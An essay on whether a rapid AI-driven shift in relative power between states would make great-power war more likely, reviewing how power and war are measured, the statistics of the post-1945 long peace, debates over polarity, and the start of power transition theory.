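# Does an AI-driven shift in power between states make great-power war more likely?

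## The question, the argument behind it, and how power and war are counted

A power shift is a change in one state's economic and military resources compared with another's. Historians and political scientists have long suspected that such shifts cause wars. More than 2,400 years ago, Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta. Modern scholars have built conflicting theories on the same idea. Some expect war when a rising state draws level with the leading one, while others think states of equal strength keep each other peaceful.

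Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that does work that once took human thought, has given the question a new form. A state with much better AI than its rivals might grow its economy faster, design better weapons, break into enemy computer networks and direct its forces more quickly. If such a lead opened within a few years, the states behind would have to decide whether to accept a weaker position or fight while they still had a chance. The main worry is war between the strongest states, because those wars have been the worst. The Second World War killed about 16.6 million people in battle, according to the count most often used in statistical studies of war.

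The case that AI makes such a war more likely needs five premises:

1. AI changes the relative capability of states (their military and economic resources compared with one another's) by a large amount, and fast.
2. Leaders see this happening, or believe that it is.
3. Power shifts of that size and speed make war more likely.
4. Nuclear weapons do not cancel the effect.
5. A state that fears losing ground has a military option worth using.

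The premises can fail separately, so the following sections test each one. Some are less necessary to the argument than others. Leaders act on what they believe, so an imagined lead could frighten them as much as a real one, and the argument might hold even if AI shifted power slowly. The premise about a military option concerns preventive war, which a state starts now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. But a war could also begin when a state that has grown stronger demands something its rival will not give up. Even if all five premises are true, the added risk could be small. "More likely" means little without knowing how likely great-power war is to begin with, and that depends on what counts as a great-power war.

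### Great powers and great-power wars

A great power is a state able to fight, and to project force against, the strongest states of its time. The definition leaves room for judgement, so researchers work from lists. Statistical studies most often use the list from the Correlates of War Project, which the political scientist J. David Singer started in the 1960s and which compiles data on states and wars since 1816. The project's *State System Membership Codebook V2024* (2024) documents a file that dates when each state became, or ceased to be, a major power. The United States enters in 1898 and China in 1950; Japan and Germany drop out in 1945 and return in 1991. Kenneth Waltz, whose theory of international politics depends on the number of great powers, thought that common sense could settle which states were great powers in any period, with some doubt about marginal cases. That is roughly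 right, but great-power wars are so few that the marginal cases change the count a good deal.

*War and Peace* (Levy 2002), a survey of research on the causes of war, defines a great-power war as one with at least one great power on each side. This excludes a great power's war against a weak state, however bloody, and a proxy war, in which one great power fights an opponent that another great power arms and funds. The definition therefore leaves out the Soviet war in Afghanistan in the 1980s and Russia's war in Ukraine, to which the United States has sent weapons but no army.

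The Korean War is the hardest case to classify. American and Chinese armies fought each other there from 1950 to 1953, and Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft. Whether it was a great-power war depends mostly on whether China, a poor country just out of a civil war, was a great power at the time. On the Correlates of War list, China is a great power from 1950, the year the war began. Levy's main count excludes Korea and has three great-power wars in the twentieth century, or five with Korea and the short Soviet-Japanese war of 1939 at Nomonhan, on the Mongolian border. The last great-power war therefore ended in 1945 or, if Korea counts, in 1953.

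Counts of great-power wars also leave out limited clashes between nuclear states, so they don't show how often great powers have come close to war. Researchers usually call a conflict a war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths. The Soviet Union and China, both nuclear powers by then, fought on their border in 1969 without reaching that number, so lists of wars omit the fighting. A missile exchange between American and Chinese ships that killed a few hundred sailors would not be listed either. It would still be among the most dangerous events since 1945, because a small clash can grow into a large war.

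### Counting capability

Power is harder to measure than war. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter in an online course on conflict research, starts from Robert Dahl's 1957 definition that A has power over B if A can get B to do what B otherwise would not. Observing this between states is almost impossible, because it requires knowing what B would have done if left alone. Researchers count resources instead and hope that states with more resources have more power.

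The usual measure of a state's power is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), described in the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017). It uses two indicators each for demographic strength (total and urban population), industrial strength (iron and steel production and energy consumption) and military strength (personnel and spending). For each year, the project calculates a state's share of the world total for each indicator, then averages the six shares. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and a state with a score of 1 would have the whole world total for every indicator. The United States in 1945 has the highest score on record, according to the *cow_nmc* manual page for peacesciencer, a software package that conflict researchers use. The latest edition of the data, the project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers 1816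 to 2022.

Take two invented states. Arvonia has a huge population, a big army and a lot of heavy industry. Belmark is small and rich. If the world makes 1,000 million tonnes of steel in a year and Arvonia makes 120 million of them, Arvonia's share of steel is 0.12. The same division for the other indicators gives these figures:

| Share of world total | Arvonia | Belmark |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 0.180 | 0.010 |
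| Urban population | 0.160 | 0.015 |
| Iron and steel production | 0.120 | 0.030 |
| Energy consumption | 0.100 | 0.025 |
| Military personnel | 0.140 | 0.010 |
| Military spending | 0.020 | 0.090 |
| **CINC (average of the six)** | **0.120** | **0.030** |

To compare just these two states, researchers usually compute a capability ratio, one state's score divided by the sum of both scores. For Arvonia that is 0.12 divided by 0.15, or 0.8. By this measure Arvonia is four times as strong as Belmark.

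That may be badly wrong. Suppose the two economies are the same size, $1.8 trillion each, but Arvonia has 900 million people and Belmark 50 million. Arvonia has to feed, house and police 18 times as many people out of the same income. Michael Beckley, a political scientist, argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that CINC and gross domestic product (GDP) both overrate poor and populous countries because they count what a country has but not what it must spend to maintain itself. Beckley proposes measuring net resources, which are what remains after a state has paid the costs of producing things, looking after its people and keeping itself secure. Because there are no long data series on those costs, Beckley uses GDP multiplied by GDP per head as a stand-in. Arvonia's income per head is $2,000 and Belmark's is $36,000, so Belmark is ahead by 18 to 1 on this measure.

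Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed a milder correction in 2020. Their "surplus domestic product" subtracts from GDP only the minimum the population needs to survive. If that minimum is $1,000 a head, Arvonia has $0.9 trillion left and Belmark $1.75 trillion, so Belmark leads by about 2 to 1. *The Balance of Power and War* reports that the various measures correlate strongly with one another. This is because most of the variation across all states and years is between very strong and very weak states, on which every measure agrees. The measures still disagree about pairs like Arvonia and Belmark, and rivalries between a populous state and a richer, more efficient one are common.

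Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested whether the capability ratio predicts who wins a militarised dispute and found that it does barely better than random guessing. They then used machine learning to predict outcomes from the same underlying data, letting the method estimate how much each of the six components matters instead of averaging them equally. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score is the probability that state A beats state B if they fight. It predicts outcomes better than the capability ratio by an order of magnitude. When Carroll and Kenkel used it in an earlier study of power and conflict by Reed and colleagues, the original conclusion did not hold. In 18 other studies that used power only as a background variable, the new score usually improved the fit.

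How the data record conflict can also reverse a result. *The Balance of Power and War* shows this with CINC scores from 1816 to 2014. Stronger states look more aggressive in data that record which state started a confrontation, but unequal pairs of states look more peaceful in data that record only that a confrontation occurred. Each result fits a different theory of war, and in both cases the predicted change in the chance of conflict is tiny. This is a reason for caution about any statistical finding on power and war, including those that favour the argument about AI.

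CINC's makers wanted to capture what scholars agreed were the main components of national strength, and they left its link with success in crises or war as an open empirical question. They also acknowledge problems in the data. An old typing error gave Russia some 15 million soldiers in 2000 instead of about 1 million, which raised its score from 0.05 to 0.11. The source for urban population changes in 2002, so a state's score may jump that year even if nothing about the state changed.

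For AI, a more basic problem than data quality is that none of the six indicators would measure a lead. Population and steel production are unrelated to it. Energy consumption would include the electricity that data centres use, but a unit of energy counts the same whether it trains a leading AI model or smelts aluminium. Military spending would include money for AI weapons, whether or not the weapons worked. The count of military personnel could even fall as a state became stronger. If Belmark replaced half its soldiers with autonomous systems that fought better, its share of the world's soldiers would fall from 0.010 to about 0.005, which would lower its CINC score from 0.030 to 0.029.

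This follows from a deliberate choice by the Correlates of War researchers, who left out political institutions and the competence of security elites because they considered these to affect how efficiently a state uses its capabilities, not to be capabilities themselves. A lead in AI is largely a gain in efficiency, since it lets a state do more with the people, energy and weapons it already has. The DOE score has the same gap because it uses the same six inputs, and a method that learns from past disputes cannot give weight to a resource that neither side had. Measures that start from GDP would pick up AI once it raised output across the economy, but they would miss a purely military gain, such as a way into a rival's command networks. The Correlates of War Project now offers a separate data set on arms technology, according to a notice on its *(NMC) Data v7 Available, New Data Host* page,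 but CINC does not use it.

Most statistical studies of power shifts therefore concern shifts in soldiers, steel, energy and population, or in GDP. Applying their findings to AI relies on an analogy that may be good but can't be tested with their data.

### How often great powers have fought

Levy writes that there has been about one great-power war a decade on average over the past five centuries. These wars have become much rarer over that time, but deadlier. Comparing the Correlates of War lists of major powers and wars gives about ten since 1816: the Crimean War, France against Austria in 1859, Prussia against Austria in 1866, France against Prussia in 1870, Russia against Japan in 1904, the First World War, two short Soviet-Japanese wars in 1938 and 1939, the Second World War, and Korea. That is one every 14 years on average up to 1953 and none in the 73 years since. The longest earlier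 gap in the same period was the 38 years from the defeat of Napoleon to the Crimean War.

The historian John Lewis Gaddis coined the term "long peace" for this absence in 1986, as Coulson notes in *Likelihood of Major War*. Scholars have proposed many causes, including nuclear weapons, but they also dispute whether there is anything to explain. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that the long peace is part of a centuries-long decline in violence. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller responded in *Only the Dead* (2019) that there was no lasting fall in the rate at which states start conflicts with one another until the Cold War ended, and that the wars that do start are as likely as ever to become enormous.

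In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019) quantified the sceptical view by testing a model on the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English pioneer of weather forecasting, had proposed the model in the 1940s. It assumes that wars begin at random at a constant rate, which in these data is one every 1.91 years on average. It also assumes that the sizes of wars follow a power law, so the probability that a war kills *x* people in battle is proportional to *x* raised to the power −α. Clauset estimated α at 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths.

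With an exponent that low, the average size of wars never settles down, no matter how many we observe, because a single new war can outweigh all the earlier ones. Clauset illustrates this by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking along a line of these people would pass long runs of tiny ones and might well conclude that giants had died out. Similarly, a few decades of small wars could mislead people into thinking that large wars had ended.

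To see whether the long peace is such a run, Clauset counted "large" wars, meaning the top quarter by size, with 26,625 battle deaths or more. Nineteen began between 1823 and 1939, one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, one every 12.8 years. Clauset then built artificial histories that kept the real starting year of every war but gave each war a size drawn at random from the real sizes, to show what one would expect if nothing about war had changed. Such a history had a 62 per cent chance of containing a 64-year stretch with five or fewer large wars. A peace like the one after 1945 is therefore unremarkable even if the underlying causes of war had not changed.

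Clauset calculated that, if large wars kept occurring at the slower post-war rate, the relative peace would have to last about another hundred years from 2003 to be statistically significant evidence that large wars had become less frequent. With no large wars at all, it would take only a few decades less. In Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset later gave the range as 100 to 140 years and added that a richer model, with information on where wars happened, who fought and why, might shorten the time needed.

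Other researchers found a change in similar data. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) used methods that search for dates when the statistical behaviour of a series changes, and that can handle a few enormous values. It found breaks around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and others around the 1830s and 1994. The unit of measurement also matters. *On the decline of war* (Spagat and van Weezel, 2018) repeated Clauset's test with battle deaths per 100,000 of world population, the right unit for estimating how likely a random person is to die in war. Pinker also uses rates per head. Clauset objects that world population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, and that the division makes the odd assumption that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen bloodier.

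Clauset's result is also weaker than headlines about it suggest. There have been so few large wars that the test could easily miss a real change, and Clauset says it rules out only a dramatic one. The test also covers all large wars, so the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s counts just as a war between the United States and China would. Clauset notes that the great powers could have become more peaceful with each other while wars elsewhere offset the decline.

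A rough calculation suggests that luck is a less likely explanation for the absence of great-power wars than for the scarcity of large wars in general. There were ten great-power wars from 1816 to 1953. If they had kept occurring at random at that rate, the chance of none in the next 73 years would be about 1 in 200, or about 1 in 70 if the two Soviet-Japanese wars and the Second World War are counted as one event. These odds somewhat overstate the case against luck, because great-power wars come in clusters (four of the ten fell between 1853 and 1871) and clustering makes long gaps more common than a constant rate implies. Still, something probably changed, though the count alone doesn't show what it was or whether it will last.

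The baseline risk of great-power war, against which "more likely" is measured, is low and uncertain. The average risk from 1816 to 1953 was about 7 per cent a year. The 73 years since then without a great-power war would be surprising at any constant rate above 4 per cent a year, but are consistent with rates far below 1 per cent. Clauset's model, which assumes that the risk of war does not change over time, gives a 43 per cent chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War, or one every 161 years, which is about 0.6 per cent a year. If the true risk of great-power war is 1 per cent a year, the risk over a decade is just under 10 per cent, and a cause that doubled the yearly risk would raise it to about 18 per cent.

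Nobody could confirm such a doubling by counting wars. If statisticians need about a century to be sure that the rate of large wars has halved, they cannot detect AI's effect on great-power wars, which are much rarer, in time for the finding to be useful. The evidence has to come from earlier shifts in power between states and from reasoning about why states fight.

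## What the number of great powers does to the risk of war

A large power shift can change the number of great powers. The United States and Japan grew into great powers in the 1890s, and Germany and Japan lost that status when they were defeated in 1945. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s over whether one, two or several great powers is safest, and each position has had capable defenders. If one side were clearly right, we could tell whether adding or removing a great power would by itself make war more or less likely.

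### Three things called polarity

Polarity is the number of great powers in the international system. A unipolar system has one, a bipolar system has two, and a multipolar system has three or more. Researchers have also used the word more loosely. Some count clusters of allied states instead of great powers, and others measure capability concentration, which is how unequal the great powers are. In *War-prone systems*, a review of the statistical work, Geller and Singer (1998) blame this loose usage for much of the confusion in the debate.

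The standard index of concentration uses each great power's share of the great powers' total capability, which researchers usually calculate from CINC scores. It divides the standard deviation of those shares by the largest standard deviation possible for that number of states. The result is 0 if all the great powers are equal and 1 if one has all the capability. Five great powers with shares of 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10 per cent score 0.5. Two great powers with 75 and 25 per cent also score 0.5, and equal great powers score 0 whether there are two of them or eight. A finding that concentration leads to war, or to peace, therefore does not establish what effect bipolarity or multipolarity has.

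Alliances need a separate measure. In *Bipolarity and War* (1984), Frank Wayman counted any group of great powers that all had defence pacts with one another as a single bloc. He added the number of blocs to the number of unattached great powers, then divided by the total number of great powers. A score of 1 means that no great power has a defence pact with another, and a low score means that they have gathered into a few tight blocs. In the mid-1950s, the United States, Britain and France formed one bloc and the Soviet Union and China another, so there were two blocs among five great powers, a score of 0.4.

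Power and alliances can combine in any way, as Wayman showed with Europe in the twentieth century:

| | Loose alignments | Two hostile blocs |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability spread among several great powers** | The 1920s | The Second World War |
| **Capability mostly in two great powers** | The early 1970s (roughly) | The early 1950s |

From 1815 to 1965, the top two powers' share of capability was almost uncorrelated with the tightness of alliances (0.01), so theories about the two need separate evidence.

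### The case for several great powers

Deutsch and Singer made the best-known case for multipolarity in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). They expected wars to become rarer and less intense as the world moved away from bipolarity.

Part of their reasoning depends on the number of pairs of great powers. Among *n* states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two great powers form one pair and five form ten. With only one pair, every dispute sets the same two states against each other, and each comes to see the other as an enemy on every issue. With ten, a state's opponent on one issue may be its partner on another, which gives it a reason to limit quarrels. More states also remain outside any given quarrel and can mediate.

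The rest of the argument is that leaders have limited attention, so a state with more rivals has less for each. If a state divides its attention equally in a system of *n* great powers, each rival gets 1/(*n* − 1) of it, which is all of it when there are two great powers, half when there are three, and a quarter when there are five. Deutsch and Singer supposed that a state has to give a rival some minimum share of its attention before it starts moving towards armed conflict. Divided attention should also slow arms races, because these need two states that watch each other closely and respond to every increase.

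But ten pairs are also ten possible wars. More great powers make war less likely overall only if the risk within each pair falls faster than the number of pairs grows. The table below sets the total risk at 1 for two great powers and calculates it for three and five under two assumptions. The first is that a pair's risk is proportional to the share of its attention that one side gives the other. The second is that war requires close attention from both sides, so the risk is proportional to the product of the two shares.

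| Great powers | Pairs | Attention per rival | Total risk if one side's attention is enough | Total risk if it takes both sides' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.63 |

So the same premises give a world of five great powers either two and a half times the risk of war in a world of two, or almost 40 per cent less. If fighting takes at least 30 per cent of a state's attention, no two of the five can fight at all. But this assumes that states divide their attention equally, which they don't. In 1914, for example, Germany gave more attention to Russia than to Japan.

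Overlapping quarrels can also do harm. Wayman points out that a state under threat in one dispute has a reason to inflame another if that would split its opponents. The Soviet Union armed Arab governments against Israel and so won friends among those that disliked communism.

Deutsch and Singer called a system stable if it kept its essential features, most of its members survived, no state became dominant and there was no large-scale war. By that definition, a peaceful world under one dominant state would be unstable. They expected multipolar systems to destroy themselves in the long run, only more slowly than tight bipolar ones, and hoped that the looser world of the 1960s would give people time to find something better. They note in a footnote that their argument takes no account of radical changes in weapons, which is a large exception if the question is about AI.

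### The case for two

Waltz also assumed that states spread their attention more thinly when there are more great powers, but he thought this was dangerous. With several great powers, leaders can misjudge who threatens whom and who will do something about it. *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (Waltz, 1988) gives the examples of Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, Germany's chancellor in 1914, and Hitler, who each hoped before a world war that their opponents would not unite. With only two great powers, each knows who its rival is and has to respond to the other's moves because nobody else can. In 1950 Harry Truman could not dismiss Korea the way Neville Chamberlain had dismissed Czechoslovakia in 1938, as a distant country about which the British knew nothing.

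The drawback of this vigilance is overreaction. Waltz thought miscalculation was much worse, because it can lead to a world war, while overreaction at worst wastes money on arms and perhaps leads to limited wars. That comparison gives too little weight to the deaths in limited wars. The wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions of people, and Korea was a great-power war or very close to one.

The other half of Waltz's case is that great powers can discipline their allies in a bipolar world, but in a multipolar world may have to follow the most reckless member of their alliance into war. In 1914 Germany and Austria-Hungary were close enough in power that Germany could not let its partner collapse, so when Austria-Hungary marched, Germany had to follow. France and Russia depended on each other in the same way. In 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal,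 the United States refused to support them and put Britain under heavy financial pressure. It could do this because their security depended on America much more than America's depended on them.

The political scientist Dale Copeland challenged this argument in 1996. The belief that bipolar systems are safer rests mainly on the Cold War, and Copeland pointed to older bipolar rivalries that ended in major war: Athens and Sparta, Rome and Carthage, and France and the Habsburgs in the sixteenth century. He argued that in a bipolar system, a declining great power considering an attack on its rising rival has only that rival to beat. If there are other great powers, they may join in against it, or stay out and end up stronger than the exhausted winner, so it needs a much larger advantage before war makes sense. A shift of power between two dominant states would then be more dangerous than the same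 shift among five.

Even Waltz did not believe that having two great powers was enough to explain the Cold War peace. The Americans and Soviets distrusted each other so deeply that he thought one of their crises would probably have led to war in earlier times, and he gave nuclear weapons much of the credit for the peace.

### The case for one

William Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that American dominance after the Soviet collapse would be durable and peaceful as long as the United States stayed involved abroad. Many scholars had expected it to be brief and turbulent. Rivalry over leadership of the system had been a main cause of earlier wars. When one state is far enough ahead, no other can follow a policy that depends on beating it, so the contest for leadership never starts. The leading state can also settle quarrels among the others, since the side it backs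 will almost certainly win. Weaker states usually do better by joining it than by arming against it.

Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011/12), agreed that there can be no great-power war in a unipolar world, because it has only one great power. If a second state became strong enough to compete, the world would already be turning bipolar or multipolar. He focused on other wars. During the Cold War, a weak state threatened by one superpower could turn to the other, and the dispute became a confrontation between two great powers that both had reason to be careful. In a unipolar world, a weak state has no other great power to turn to. If it is unsure of the leader's intentions, it may try to build up its own forces, and the leader may go to war to stop it. If the leader withdraws from world affairs, the states below it may fight one another.

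Monteiro supported this with counts from the Correlates of War data. The counts include only the United States and the Soviet Union as great powers from 1946 to 1989, and only the United States after that. A "great-power year" is one great power for one year, so five great powers add five great-power years each calendar year. The last row divides the same wars by calendar years instead.

| | Multipolar, 1816–1945 | Bipolar, 1946–1989 | Unipolar, 1990–2011 |
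|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Share of them spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per great-power year | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.182 |
| Wars per calendar year | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

By Monteiro's measures, unipolarity is the most warlike system by a wide margin. The United States fought Iraq over Kuwait in 1991 and Serbia over Kosovo in 1999, then fought in Afghanistan and Iraq, and was at war in 13 of the 22 unipolar years. But wars per great-power year measures how often the average great power goes to war, not how often any great power does. Per calendar year, the multipolar period had the most wars involving a great power, with one beginning every four years on average, and the bipolar period had the fewest.

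Wohlforth (2012) objected to the article's framing in his review, *Article Review 17*. He called the unipolar period the most peaceful since the modern state system took shape in the seventeenth century, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of deaths, or the chance that any given state is at war or any given person dies in organised violence. He described Monteiro's two measures as "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". More than 90 per cent of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990 came from fighting insurgents in those two countries after the original governments had fallen. Wohlforth doubted that a theory about pressures on states could explain these campaigns.

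Wohlforth also conceded that his 1999 argument covered only conflict among the major powers, and that American strength alone did not explain why there was so little of it. The United States also had to choose to provide security in the regions that mattered most. In his later book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro grants that military dominance brings significant benefits but expects it to lead Washington into frequent wars. The two scholars differ less than their titles suggest. Both think that a dominant state deters serious rivals, and neither denies that the United States fought many wars against weak states.

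Unipolarity rules out a great-power war between America and China only if China doesn't count as a great power. In Monteiro's scheme, China and Russia were "major powers" in 2011, able to defend themselves against the United States but without its reach. The Correlates of War list has China as a great power from 1950, so by that list a war between America and China in 2011 would have been a great-power war. The case for unipolarity also rests on Wohlforth's claim that nobody would dare to challenge a state so far ahead. That claim isn't true by definition, and it becomes weaker as the lead shrinks.

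### What the statistical tests found

In 1972 Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published the test that later studies built on. They measured how concentrated capability was among the great powers from 1820 to 1965, mostly at five-year intervals, and compared it with how much war those powers fought over the following five years, counted in nation-months (one state at war for one month). In the nineteenth century, more war followed when capability was more concentrated, which is consistent with the view that a balance of power keeps the peace. In the twentieth century, higher concentration went with less war, which is consistent with the view that dominance keeps the peace.

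Wayman used much of the same data but examined capability and alliances separately. For capability, Wayman called a system bipolar if the two strongest states held more than half of all great-power capability. By that standard the great powers were multipolar 34 per cent of the time between 1815 and 1965, and 27 per cent of the wars that involved a great power began in those years, so such wars were, if anything, slightly less frequent in multipolar years. But three-quarters of the wars that began in multipolar years were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of those that began in bipolar years were small. Wayman's explanation, which is close to Waltz's, is that a great power that does not need its allies can leave an ally to face the consequences of that ally's own quarrel.

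The results for alliances reversed between centuries, as those for concentration had. A loosening of alliances tended to come before less war in the twentieth century (a correlation of −0.48) but before more war in the nineteenth (0.31). Wayman suggested that when hostility rose in the nineteenth century, states left their blocs to keep their options open, so hostility both loosened alliances and caused wars. The data included no measure of hostility that could test this. None of Wayman's correlations accounted for as much as half of the variation in the amount of war.

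Bruce Bueno de Mesquita had found the opposite about alliances in the twentieth century, with more war following when there were more clusters of allied states, and so more pairs of clusters. The results seem to differ because the researchers counted different things. Bueno de Mesquita included all states, not only great powers. In the data for 1960, Finland and Mongolia formed a cluster of their own, and adding it to ten others raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55, as much as adding NATO would have. The 1950s are among the most multipolar decades in his series but the most bipolar in Wayman's. Wayman compared the new measure with eight published indicators of how far alliances had divided the world into blocs, some of which were negatively correlated with each other.

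William Thompson's 1986 study went back further, to 1494, and identified the leading states by their strength at sea. From then until 1983, these states fought less when one of them dominated, or nearly did, than when two or more were evenly matched. This supports Wohlforth's side, but the result depends heavily on measuring power by navies. Britain had by far the strongest fleet after 1815, so by Thompson's measure the world was at or near unipolarity in decades that Monteiro and most others call multipolar.

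In *Empirical Support for Systemic and Dyadic Explanations of International Conflict*, Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman (1988) tested together whether the distribution of power, the number of poles and how tightly states clustered around them affected the risk of war from 1816 to 1965. They found no sign that any of them did. Their estimate of the incentives facing individual states did help to predict how European crises turned out. Nobody had found a stable answer about the system's effects, probably because great-power wars are rare. A footnote reports that such wars began in only 6 of the 140 years with full data, and that one model could not be run on them because it had more variables than cases.

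*The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War* (Mansfield 1992) may resolve the contradiction between the centuries. Mansfield found that the frequency of war followed an upside-down U, highest at middling levels of concentration and lower when the great powers were either nearly equal or very unequal. A researcher who looked only at a period of low concentration would see war rise with concentration, and one who looked only at a period of high concentration would see it fall. That fits the 1972 pattern fairly well, since the American share of world capability in the middle of the twentieth century was larger than any state's in the nineteenth. Mansfield also separated the number of great powers from the inequality among them. Both affected war, and the effect of each depended on the level of the other, so whether five great powers are safer than two would depend on how equal the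 five are. I would treat the curve with some caution, though.

A curve fits a small number of wars more easily than a straight line does, whether or not the true relationship is curved.

The most recent test, *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin 2024), argues that systems with three great powers ("tripolar" systems) are more prone to great wars than any other kind, because any two of the three can combine to destroy the third, which has nobody left to ally with. Suppose the three have 9, 6 and 3 units of power, and the winners of a war split the loser's power two to one in favour of the stronger. The weakest state ends with 5 units to its partner's 13 if it joins the strongest, and with 6 to 12 if it joins the middle one. Motin therefore expects the two weaker states to ally against the strongest. Others have drawn the opposite conclusion, reasoning that each state knows it cannot let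 either of the others swallow the third, so it will always help the victim, and nobody gains by attacking.

Motin's evidence comes from the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC and from China in the third and sixth centuries AD. Motin chose these cases because they have little in common except their three great powers. But because they are all tripolar, they cannot show on their own that other systems are more peaceful. In both Chinese cases, the country had also broken apart and rival rulers wanted to reunite it, which would have encouraged war however many rulers there were.

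### Three systems and a handful of wars

Statistical studies of how the number of great powers affects the risk of war have a very small sample. On the usual reading, there have been three systems since 1816: one multipolar, one bipolar and one unipolar. The studies cover a century and a half or more and include thousands of observations of states and years, but these all come from the same three systems.

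The risk of war varied as much within the multipolar period as it did between systems. That period included the long calm before the Crimean War, the cluster of wars that followed it, and both world wars. James Fearon, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, describes the nineteenth century as extraordinarily peaceful. Something other than polarity must explain why multipolar systems produced both the calm after Napoleon and the world wars.

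The Cold War is the only bipolar period in the data since 1816, and its peace does not settle whether bipolarity prevents war. If great-power wars had kept starting at their 1816 to 1945 rate, the chance of none in the 44 years from 1946 to 1989 would have been about 1 in 20, or about 1 in 11 if the two Soviet-Japanese wars and the Second World War count as one event. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but it can't be ruled out. Nuclear weapons could also explain the peace, because they arrived at the same time as bipolarity. Copeland's older examples of bipolar systems, which had no nuclear weapons, ended in war.

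The findings also depend heavily on how researchers classify states. Wayman's rule makes the great powers bipolar for about two-thirds of the years from 1815 to 1965, whereas Waltz counted only the world after 1945 as bipolar. The Korean War, the Cold War's only candidate for a great-power war, is even more awkward to classify. If China was a great power in 1950, the war was between two great powers, but the world had at least three and was not bipolar. If China was not, the world was bipolar and the great powers were at peace with each other.

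Scholars also disagree about how many great powers there are today. Motin counts three: the United States, China and Russia. Others count two, and Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks still see a unipolar world. Critics of Brooks and Wohlforth in *Foreign Affairs* object that great powers have never had to be equals, since nobody disputes that Austria-Hungary and the Soviet Union were great powers. The result of any test that includes the past two decades will depend on which count the researcher accepts.

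The best-supported claim about power itself is that wars tend to be larger, though not necessarily more frequent, when capability is spread among several states that depend on one another. This result depends heavily on the two world wars, but it also makes sense, since a system with more great powers has more that can be drawn into a war. Tight alliance blocs seem to have been dangerous in the twentieth century but not in the nineteenth. One dominant state makes a contest for leadership unlikely while its lead lasts, though it may often fight weaker states. The historical record does not justify assigning a particular risk of war to a world of two, three or five great powers. Geller and Singer note that studies of whole systems have produced fewer solid findings than studies of pairs of states.

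These studies also compare settled systems, but the danger in a power shift may lie in the transition between them. Monteiro's theory deliberately leaves out how a unipolar world might end and whether the change would be violent. The five-yearly data omit the years of the most important change, when a multipolar world became bipolar, because researchers took readings in 1938 and 1946 to keep the world wars from distorting the measurements. The Second World War caused that change, so polarity in this case was as much a result of great-power war as a possible cause of it. The only other such change since 1816, from two great powers to one, came between 1989 and 1991, when the Soviet Union gave up its empire and then fell apart without fighting the United States.

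## Whether war follows when one state catches up with another

A power transition is a power shift in which a rising state catches up with the leading one or overtakes it. Two old theories disagree about whether this makes war more likely. According to balance-of-power theory, rough equality keeps the peace because neither side can expect to win, and the danger comes when one state pulls far ahead. According to power transition theory, a clear leader keeps the peace because no other state can beat it, and the danger comes when a rival draws level. If AI helped a trailing state catch up, war would become less likely under the first theory and more likely under the second. If AI widened the leader's margin, the predictions would be reversed.

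A simple example shows why equal power could seem either to cause war or to prevent it. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100 to each, and a war would do 40 worth of damage to each. At even odds, each expects to gain 10 by fighting (50 less 40), so both would rather fight than give up the prize. If the odds are 90 to 10, the strong state expects to gain 50 and the weak one to lose 30, so the weak state gives way. If the damage rises to 60, each side expects to lose 10 by fighting at even odds, so neither attacks, but at 90 to 10 the strong state still expects to gain 30. Equality is therefore dangerous when war would do little damage compared with the value of the prize, and safe when the damage would be large. The example leaves out bargaining. Two states that knew the odds could split the prize and avoid the damage of a war.

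### The hierarchy and the challenger

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in a 1958 textbook, *World Politics*, and tested it with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). Organski pictured the world as a pyramid, with a dominant state at the top, a few great powers under it, and middle and small powers below them. The dominant state shapes the rules on trade, borders and diplomacy to suit itself and its friends. Most strong states accept these rules because they benefit from them. But a large country that industrialises late may gain on the leader for decades, and by the time it is strong, others have written the rules. Organski called such a state dissatisfied if it thinks its territory, trade or prestige falls short of its strength. In his theory, war becomes likely when a dissatisfied state approaches the leader's strength, which researchers often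 take to mean at least 80 per cent of it.

Organski expected the challenger to strike first, perhaps before it had caught up. This is the weakest step in the theory, because a state that is gaining on its rival usually does better by waiting, while the declining state has more reason to fight soon. *The War Ledger* partly solves this problem by placing the wars after the overtaking, but a state that is already ahead and still growing can often get what it wants without fighting.

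### Five wars in twenty pairs

Organski and Kugler measured strength by gross national product (GNP). They studied "contenders", meaning the strongest state and any rival with at least 80 per cent of its GNP, or the top three states if no rival came that close. This definition gave them only 20 cases between 1860 and 1975, each a pair of states in a period of about 20 years.

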